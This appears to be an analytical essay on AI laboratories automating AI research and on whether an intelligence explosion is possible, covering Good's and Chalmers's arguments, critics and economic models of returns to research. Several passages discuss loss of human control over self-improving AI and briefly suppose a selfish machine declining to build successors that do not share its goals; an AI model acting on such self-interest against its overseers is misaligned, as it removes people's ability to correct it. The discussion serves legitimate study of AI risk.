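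A model that writes good code is both a product to sell and the main tool for automating AI research. Every improvement for paying customers therefore also helps the laboratory, and the customers help fund it. This overlap weakens the argument, often made, that revenue shows these companies are ordinary businesses. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that making AI better at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority at the leading companies. A firm that cared only about profit might well have the same priority, at least for now.

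### Wanting control and risking its loss

In their statements, these companies firmly favor keeping AI under human control. Altman proposes first solving the "alignment problem", which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act on what people collectively want over the long term. Only then would he focus on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Suleyman includes limits in his definition of what he is building. Anthropic lists loss of control among the dangers of full self-improvement, because rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until people can no longer understand or correct them.

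The steps in Altman's plan are hard to follow in order, because OpenAI wants its automated researcher to make progress on "deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express. A powerful AI system would therefore help to solve the problem of how to trust powerful AI systems. One reasonable defence is that a weaker system under close supervision might help people work out how to control a stronger one, which could then help with the next. But the company would still have to build quite capable systems before it had a guarantee that they could be trusted, and it would need some other reason to trust their work on alignment.

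The companies are best described as accepting a risk, because they acknowledge, as the Los Angeles Times reports, that they lack clear ways to keep ever more capable models safely under human control, and they continue to make the models more capable. Criminal law has long distinguished intent from recklessness. A court can find that a man who drives through a village at 150 kilometres an hour is reckless without proof that he wanted to hit anybody. Critics who accuse AI developers of seeking an uncontrollable machine are making a charge that is harder to prove than recklessness. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls self-improving AI "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", and someone can agree with him without believing that anyone wants a disaster.

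Perrigo (2026) writes in the *TIME* article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to make it a reality. Favaro and Clark explain why Anthropic continues. They argue that if one laboratory stopped by itself, another would take the lead and little else would change. If the most careful developers slowed down while the least careful caught up, everyone might be less safe. Altman used much the same reasoning when he wrote to Musk about Google in 2015.

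Every developer can say this about the others, and if each thinks it is more careful than the rest, they all have a reason to continue. As a partial way out, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. But the means of verification do not exist yet, and Favaro and Clark themselves explain that such means would be hard to create, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. So the statement requires nothing of Anthropic today. The company has said it will work on verification, and how much effort it puts into this would be a better sign of its intentions.

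### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others. Staff made their own appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

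This is strong evidence that these executives do not want to lose control of their machines. It is much weaker evidence that they have given up on superintelligence, since they can ask for slower development and still want to reach it. Automation also continued while they were asking. In the week after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its research and development on models, with people supervising.

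Commercial interest could explain some of the support, because a slowdown that bound everyone would spare the leading companies a very expensive race and might preserve their lead. It could also explain some of the opposition, since a slowdown might mean fewer orders for Nvidia, which sells the chips. We cannot judge the proposal by these motives, but they are a reason to pay more attention to what companies commit to than to who endorsed the essay.

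### Belief or marketing

A company that tells investors it is about to build the most important machine in history has a reason to exaggerate. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement seemed to be "their new AGI", a new name for the company's great promise. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi accuses Altman of using his essay to persuade people that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. An executive could both overstate how close superintelligence is and understate how dangerous it would be.

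Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each and kept their names out of the results. This comes close to a test of whether the talk is only marketing, since people inside the laboratories might admit that if nobody could identify them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 worried that people and institutions would fail to keep up.

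All the participants from the leading companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed such scenarios and were encouraged to do so. One said that leaders brought up the worries unprompted. The academics described a very different atmosphere, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of telling a brilliant research idea from a mediocre one.

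Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews include doubts, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive. One company researcher objected to the idea that the process is absent today and will suddenly start working, because the change looked much more gradual to him.

The 20 out of 25 figure describes the people interviewed, not AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. They found seven participants by searching for literature on self-improvement and recruited ten through personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety research training programme. People who find the subject silly had less reason to spend an hour discussing it. A single author developed the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude helped classify some answers, so nobody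 measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

The sample is less of a problem for judging whether the official line is marketing, because even a few frank insiders could have called it a story for investors, and the paper reports none who did so about their own employer. Sincere insiders can still be wrong, however. Participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the laboratories, so the companies may have collected people who already agreed with them. The more sceptical participants also said that investors reward laboratories for large promises, while reviewers reward academics for criticism. A researcher can sincerely want to build an automated scientist and still work for a company that exaggerates how soon it will have one, so these companies' statements about their goals are more trustworthy than their predictions of when they will achieve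 them.

The interviews also suggest that the ambition is less common elsewhere. A professor from China said that the country's AI companies were "very application oriented" and "just want to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression, but if it is right, companies can be able to build large models without wanting to build a superintelligence.

### Whether the singularity has begun

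Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) reported heated debate about the post on social media and suggested that new research might prove Altman right. Musk announced in January 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and Altman made a similar remark on a podcast later that year.

Altman wrote that we are past the "event horizon", a term Vinge's school uses for the point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Yet he went on to predict systems with novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He also wrote that most of the path ahead was "now lit". We are not past an event horizon in Vinge's sense if Altman can see that far ahead.

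Most of the post fits the accelerating-change school better. Altman described progress as a long exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". An exponential has no special date when a takeoff could start.

On the intelligence explosion, Altman wrote that existing tools help researchers build better ones, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded in the same sentence that it is not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy. A larva may die before it matures, so the phrase supports a prediction that the explosion will come better than a claim that it has begun. Altman therefore claimed much less in the body of the post than in its first line.

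More charitably, Altman may have meant that the world is now committed to superintelligence, even if daily life still feels normal. Someone who falls into a very large black hole would likewise notice nothing unusual at the horizon, though they could no longer turn back. But when OpenAI later supported Amodei's call, it treated the pace of development as something people could still choose.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replies to Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He first complains that neither has defined the word, and notes that Musk was already making such remarks in 2017. He then tries several definitions. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, he argues, it has not happened, because people can still switch the machines off and fail to do so mainly out of greed.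 If it means people merging with computers, as Kurzweil hopes, it plainly has not happened yet. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, today's systems fall far short. Marcus lists ten things that an AI at least as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems can do no more than two.

His point about definitions is the strongest, since no evidence could count against a claim that nobody has made precise. His point about control is weaker. An off switch only helps if someone notices in time that they should use it, and if greed really keeps people from doing so, it offers less protection than he suggests. He also cites companies that cut staff because of AI and then quietly hired people again. This shows that AI did not replace those workers as well as their employers had hoped, but it is weak evidence about AI research, where a system could greatly speed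 up progress before it could run a customer service department.

Marcus does not rule out superintelligence, but he expects it to arrive after this decade, if at all, and thinks it could escape human control unless work on safety improves a great deal. He prefers Hassabis's phrase, which places us in the "foothills", to those of the other executives.

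## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Some executives say the takeoff has started, and critics such as Marcus say it has not. They are arguing about a process that Good described in 1965. Whether that process is possible is a separate question from whether it has begun. The argument that it is possible is short and deductive, so a reader can accept or reject each step without knowing how good this year's models are.

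### Good's argument and its condition

By 1959 Good was already writing that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The version that most writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
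2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

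The condition that the machine be docile applies only to the last step. A machine that was not docile could still design better machines, so the explosion would go ahead, but people would have no assurance that the results served them. In Good's argument, people also depend on the machine's own advice about how to control it. This is close to OpenAI's plan, which hopes that an automated researcher will make progress on alignment. Despite the danger, Good opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early.

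There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010) closes most of this gap in *The Singularity*. If people built the machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. So if it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. This argument works only if being a better designer means being able to design a better machine. An architect can also be better than another by drawing the same house in half the time, and a machine with only that advantage would produce the same successor sooner, not a more intelligent one.

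### Chalmers's stricter version

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and published his version of the argument the next year. He wanted to state it so exactly that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. He uses "AI" for any system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

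1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He also attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

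Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or, as the philosopher John Searle argued, that a simulated brain might have no mind at all. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that produced apparently superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

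### Methods that can be taken further

The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, the standard method of creating human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, because parents have no easy way to improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is also not obviously extendible beyond a certain point, because making a copy more exact does not make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further.

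Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had made much the same argument. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

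One objection is that human intelligence is already at or near the upper limit. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached that limit. Good argued more concretely that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a constraint that would not apply to a machine fixed to the floor. He also suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a firm or a country can be too large. That limit would apply to machines too, but he thought other explanations of the evidence were more acceptable.

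A more current doubt is whether extending today's method can produce the ideas that better AI would need. Klainerman asks what training objective could have led to the discovery of calculus, or from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. If the next advances in AI require new concepts of that order, scaling up the same training may never produce them. But natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and some of their descendants invented calculus. So an optimising process can produce inventors of new concepts without selecting for those concepts. However, evolution took billions of years, and its success does not show that training on text will do the same.

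### The proportionality premise

Chalmers rests the third premise on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers. If it is also a 10 per cent better designer, it can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least

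1.1ⁿ

A hundredfold increase, which Chalmers gives as an example of what superintelligence might require, takes 49 generations.

If each gain is instead half the size of the last, 10 per cent is followed by 5 per cent and then 2.5. Every machine still designs a better one, for ever, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches a limit of about 1.21. Good's reasoning fits both cases because it contains no premise about the size of the improvements.

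The thesis need only hold for a few dozen generations within one family of designs. Chalmers still considered it the most promising target for opponents. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

He defends the thesis only briefly, saying that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 per cent. His example is that Alan Turing seems only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example. The first is that it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and one early observation cannot show that gains stay large later on. The second is that it confuses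 intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have done what he did. Both objections succeed against the example, which leaves the proportionality thesis with little support but does not show that it is false.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A machine can be 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers only if intelligence is a quantity. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, rejected this assumption in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems, such as being an octopus or being human. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

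The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see anyone use it to set limits on AI. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky explained that the argument fails because "all possible problems" includes worlds where the past is no guide to the future, and ours is not one of them. He compares several ways of predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well with one particular coin. A rule that learns from the flips so far does nearly as well with that coin and far better with most others. A person can also notice that the results repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, which the learning rule would miss. Each predictor copes with a wider range of coins than the last, so it makes sense to call one more general than another.

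The example in this reply shows that the person is a more general predictor than the learning rule, but not by what percentage. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that any reduction of it to a single linear scale is arbitrary. AI systems are hard to place on such a scale because they sometimes combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another, such as its logarithm, on which it does not.

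Chalmers therefore restates the argument without referring to intelligence. It needs only some ability, G, with two properties: people can build systems that have more of it than they do, and each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. His example is programming skill. Any other ability, H, such as skill at science, war or making peace, will then explode too if enough growth in G always brings some growth in H. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that scientific skill would rise with programming skill than that happiness would, and he treats each link as a question of fact. The restated argument is more secure, but anyone defending it must also show which abilities would rise together.

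### A program that only gets better at chess

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, illustrates the difference between G and H. Getting better at chess did not make it better at writing chess programs, so it came no closer to designing its successor. As Klainerman puts it, the program improved within a fixed framework that humans had designed. This kind of self-improvement can continue for a very long time without starting an intelligence explosion.

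The people who built AlphaZero are a better example of what Chalmers needs, because they gave a machine an ability far beyond their own. Chalmers relies on this possibility when he considers abilities that do not improve along with design skill. A machine that is excellent at design but mediocre at chemistry might still build one that excels at chemistry, so a weak correlation between design skill and other abilities is less of an obstacle than it first appears.

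Progress can be very fast without recursive self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and played Go far above human level after three days of playing itself. MIRI cites it as an example of rapid gain without anything like a seed AI. Sudden progress by itself is therefore not evidence of Good's mechanism.

Thorstad notes that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess and Go programs have risen only linearly, as has performance in weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves. He infers that even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. In chess, however, this depends on the scale. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. Linear growth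 in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, so Chalmers's warning about rescaled measures applies to sceptics too. Thorstad's challenge to name a measure of machine intelligence that both grows exponentially and matters for design is harder to answer.

### One designer or a whole civilisation

Chollet also objected to Good's account of who designs intelligent machines. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence, and reports that he expects civilisation and AI to raise human intelligence at a linear pace. According to a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet places most human intelligence outside the brain, in civilisation, and regards the environment as the present bottleneck. He points to children with ordinary human brains who grow up without human company and never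 acquire language or normal human behaviour.

Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but no individual could build a modern AI model, which takes chip factories, decades of published research and a large staff. A machine that beat each of these people at their own work might still be a worse designer than all of them together. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of artefacts. An engineer today has much the same brain as one in 1500 but far more techne, which is what makes it possible to build computers.

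The economist Robin Hanson had raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's view in 2008, in an exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations that people across an economy copy and trade, so it would be very hard for a single local project to outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet people went to the Moon, and that a mind able to rewrite its own design has no precedent in economic history.

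MIRI gives three replies to Chollet. First, it makes little difference whether the designer is one agent or a hundred, provided they act coherently. In his 1962 paper, Good had already described machines linked so closely that whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. Such links would spare them the slow speech that handicaps human committees. Second, children need human company because every child in the past had it, so evolution never had to produce a brain that could do without it. Engineers are not bound by that history. Third, a machine might rebuild civilisation's knowledge for itself. Humanity taught itself without aliens to learn from, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go without studying any human games.

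The Go example is weaker than it looks, because everything there is to know about Go follows from its rules, and a computer can produce all the evidence it needs by playing. But nobody can reliably work out the melting point of an untested alloy without melting it. A machine could therefore regenerate the part of civilisation's knowledge that comes from thought, but it would have to inherit the part that comes from experiment or repeat the experiments.

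Hanson's objection holds up better against these replies, but it applies only to the claim that one machine could race ahead of the rest of the world. An economy full of machine researchers that traded improvements could still accelerate enormously, and Hanson expected machine minds to bring much faster growth. If he is right, the explosion would have no single source, and no one laboratory could claim it or stop it.

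### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the deeper ones take longer to catch. Drug discovery, farming and chip design all now need much more research for each advance than they once did. To raise machine intelligence by several orders of magnitude, the self-improvement loop would have to run many times, and even a slight fall in returns would compound with each round. He grants that research slows partly because there is more knowledge to keep track of, and that machines would do this better than people. But the main cause is that the remaining problems are harder, which would slow more intelligent machines too.

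Thorstad makes the same complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ways progress might stay easy after the first human-level machine. For example, engineers could simplify an emulated brain so that it ran faster, or train a system on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both plausible, but argues that they are the kind of improvements any new technology gets early on, and that adding the library's contents is a gain that can be made only once.

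The best reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find is that the number of researchers may grow as research advances. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models allow runaway growth despite this difficulty. When AI researchers make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more of them. Growth accelerates if the workforce expands fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, and whether it does is an empirical question. Ord adds that these models describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because they produce more workers but not cleverer ones. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since the same workers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

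### Smarter tools and no more laboratories

If a research community gets better software but no new laboratories, the time its experiments take limits how much faster it can work. When scientists spend nine-tenths of their time reading, calculating and writing, and one-tenth waiting for experiments, better software can make them at most ten times as fast, even if it reduces the first part to nothing. If experiments take half their time, even perfect software only doubles their speed. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to algorithms, where the slowest component sets the limit, and he warns that factories, mines and power plants are hard to make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

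The scientists could do better than this if their tools also helped them choose experiments. A group that finds the answer in its third trial instead of its thirtieth saves nine-tenths of its laboratory time without adding equipment. How much time can be saved this way depends on the field. In AI research, the laboratory equipment is mostly chips, and the tools run on the same chips, so they compete with the experiments for computing time.

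Intelligence may rise in every generation in such a community, as Chalmers's thesis requires, while the pace stays ordinary. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new system needs three months of training and testing, however clever its designer is, the 49 generations of 10 per cent that lead to a hundredfold increase would take a little over twelve years. That would be astonishingly fast by historical standards, but much slower than the weeks or days that Vinge imagined, and people would have time to notice it.

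It isn't clear where the missing laboratories fit in Chalmers's scheme. If the researchers could design better minds but lack the equipment, the shortage is a defeater and the premises still hold. If being able to do something includes having the means, they never had the capacity and the third premise fails. Chalmers admits that the line is blurred and thinks this doesn't matter much. But the distinction matters to anyone who hears the conclusion without its qualification, because the qualified claim, "superintelligence will come, absent defeaters", is easy to accept if defeaters include a shortage of chips.

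### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorts defeaters into circumstances and motives. Circumstances include war, accidents and shortages of energy or money. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when a resource runs out, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+.

He thinks motives are the more likely defeaters. People might lose interest in building AI+ as it came closer, or governments might forbid it. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be a defeater of this kind, and its success would not make any of Chalmers's premises false. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because trying would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. Altman used similar reasoning about Google, and Favaro and Clark used it about Anthropic's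 rivals.

A selfish machine might also not want to design a much better replacement, as Good noticed in 1962. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting bigger. Chalmers likewise allows that an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that successors were not in its interest. Like its makers, such a machine would need some assurance that the next one shared its goals. Good's proposal helps only if a machine that has rebuilt itself many times still has the goals it started with.

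A proponent can answer that one AI+ that strongly prefers to create greater minds would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that machine comes first. If it arrives among other machines that oppose it, they might be able to block it.

### The routes that researchers see now

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes Legg, set out their view of the path beyond human-level AI. They describe artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Chollet would find this harder to fault than Good's comparison with the cleverest individual, because an organisation already has much of the knowledge and equipment that one brain lacks.

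They describe four routes, which could run in parallel. Developers could scale up a human-level system with more computing power, or find a new paradigm to replace the present one. Superintelligence could also arise from very large groups of cooperating agents, none of which is superintelligent by itself. Finally, AI could improve AI recursively. Only this last route is Good's mechanism, although it could speed up the others. The scaling route is Chalmers's extendible method, and the group route depends more on the number of agents than on the quality of any one of them. Refuting the proportionality thesis would therefore rule out recursive improvement but not the other three routes.

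The group route draws on an extrapolation from Genewein and colleagues, who estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so each copy of today's systems could, hypothetically, be replaced by more copies than there are people.

They see obstacles on every route. Each further step in ability may need exponentially more computing power, in which case even a tenfold increase every year would produce only steady progress. High-quality training data could run out, although systems might produce their own by acting in simulations and in the real world. More advanced systems may be so expensive to run that far fewer copies exist. Any work that still needs people would slow down the rest. Citing Thorstad, they call sustained hyperbolic growth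 a strong assumption, and they expect friction to turn it into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. They do not know when growth would start to slow, and say only that nobody can rule out further acceleration over the next few years.

### What follows if the premises hold

Suppose that people build a human-level machine using a method that can be extended, that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence, and that nothing stops the process. Then each generation of machines can build a more intelligent one, until machines are far more intelligent than humans.

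The argument does not establish how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Chalmers concludes that the later steps would be quick only by adding a premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than a brain. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that an explosion needs growth this extreme, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. But twenty years is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allows, so part of Thorstad's case is against a speed that Chalmers never claimed. Thorstad's doubts about proportionality, however, apply at any speed. Ord also describes growth that eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date, so knowing that growth is faster than exponential is not enough to know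 what kind of explosion to expect.

The argument also doesn't imply a date. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 paper and later predicted such a machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. All three predictions failed, so they are evidence against the forecasters' assumptions about hardware and research, but not against the argument, which is equally compatible with 2030 and 2300.

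The argument neither sets a limit on machine intelligence nor proves that none exists. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no limit near the level of uninspired human work. Chalmers expects physics to impose a limit and argues only that humans are probably nowhere near it. His conclusion requires proportional gains to continue until machines are as far above us as we are above mice, and does not cover the generation after that.

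## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion mainly because ideas get harder to find, which people can at least try to measure. Economists have worked out how large the returns to research would have to be for an explosion to occur, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 METR looked inside Anthropic for signs that one had started.

AI can speed up AI research without the acceleration sustaining itself. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stop growing. For example, giving every researcher a coding assistant might double the speed of a laboratory's progress, which then stays at the new speed. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the better models from the faster research would have to speed it up again, by enough to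 make up for the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

### The simplest model of the loop

In a hypothetical case, AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. When their software efficiency, *A*, doubles, a given level of ability needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can do twice as much research each month.

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research effort, *E*, doubles once. In suitable units,

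A = E^r and dE/dt = cA

where *c* depends on the number of chips. If *r* is 0.7, doubling all the effort that anyone has ever put in makes software only 1.6 times as efficient. If *r* is 1.2, it makes software 2.3 times as efficient.

To double *A*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled in the meantime. Each doubling therefore takes

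2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This factor is below 1 when *r* is above 1, and above 1 when *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest go like this:

| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

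At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 110 months in total. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing even though machines do all of the research. Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* against Good, who thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

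### Where the series would stop

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes efficiency would become infinite after 110 months. He suggests treating the infinity as physicists often do, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date. For example, if one pass through the feedback loop always takes at least a month, the *r* = 1.2 curve fails once its doubling time drops below that.

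The curve could still hold for much of the growth before then. Its first 22 doublings each take more than a month, and together they make software about four million times as efficient. Ord argues that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time can still cover a very large range of capabilities, and that such a model would count as a success. But efficiency might reach its limits earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of what a chip can do, so research can at most double its speed.

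Ord also separates two effects that *r* combines. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as efficiency rises, at a rate he calls β. With an AI workforce that grows in step with *A*, his equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

and growth runs away only if λ is larger than β. In these terms *r* is λ divided by β. A million copies of one model might well duplicate more work than a million different people would, which would lower λ and make a runaway less likely. On the other hand, copies might be easier to coordinate.

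Ord gives dA/dt = A log A as an example of growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite. The growth rate rises linearly with the number of doublings, so the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with no finite sum. At an early stage, this pattern would be hard to distinguish from a hyperbola using historical data.

### When experiments need chips

The simplest model also leaves out the chips that experiments need. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

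How much this slows the loop depends on whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by trying ideas on much smaller models first. Economists call inputs complements when each needs the other, and substitutes when more of one can replace some of the other. Runaway improvement on a fixed stock of chips requires research labour and computing power for experiments to be fairly good substitutes.

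Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research, using changes in how leading laboratories combined the two as their relative prices changed. They came out as substitutes in one model and as complements in the other, which allowed for useful experiments getting larger as the best AI models do. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Even a clear answer would have come from a period when people did nearly all of the research and were expensive. With a nearly unlimited supply of AI researchers, chips would be much scarcer relative to labour than they have ever been, so the past mix is weak evidence of how a laboratory would cope.

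The software itself can also contain a bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total cost by a quarter. The next doubling cuts it by another eighth of the original cost, and further doublings can never bring the total below half the original. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, in which progress is rapid on whatever AI is good at and then stalls on the rest. They think the biggest gains are likely in tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, with smaller gains in tasks whose results take many, such as designing a new type of model.

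Money could relieve some of these shortages. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This is already happening within single companies. Such a loop is slower than one in software, because someone has to build the data centres and the power supply.

### How strong the loop has to be

Real laboratories are a long way from the simplest model, since people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace the single condition *r* > 1 with a product of three quantities:

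(returns to research) × (how much research effort rises with AI capability) × (how much capability rises with software efficiency) > 1

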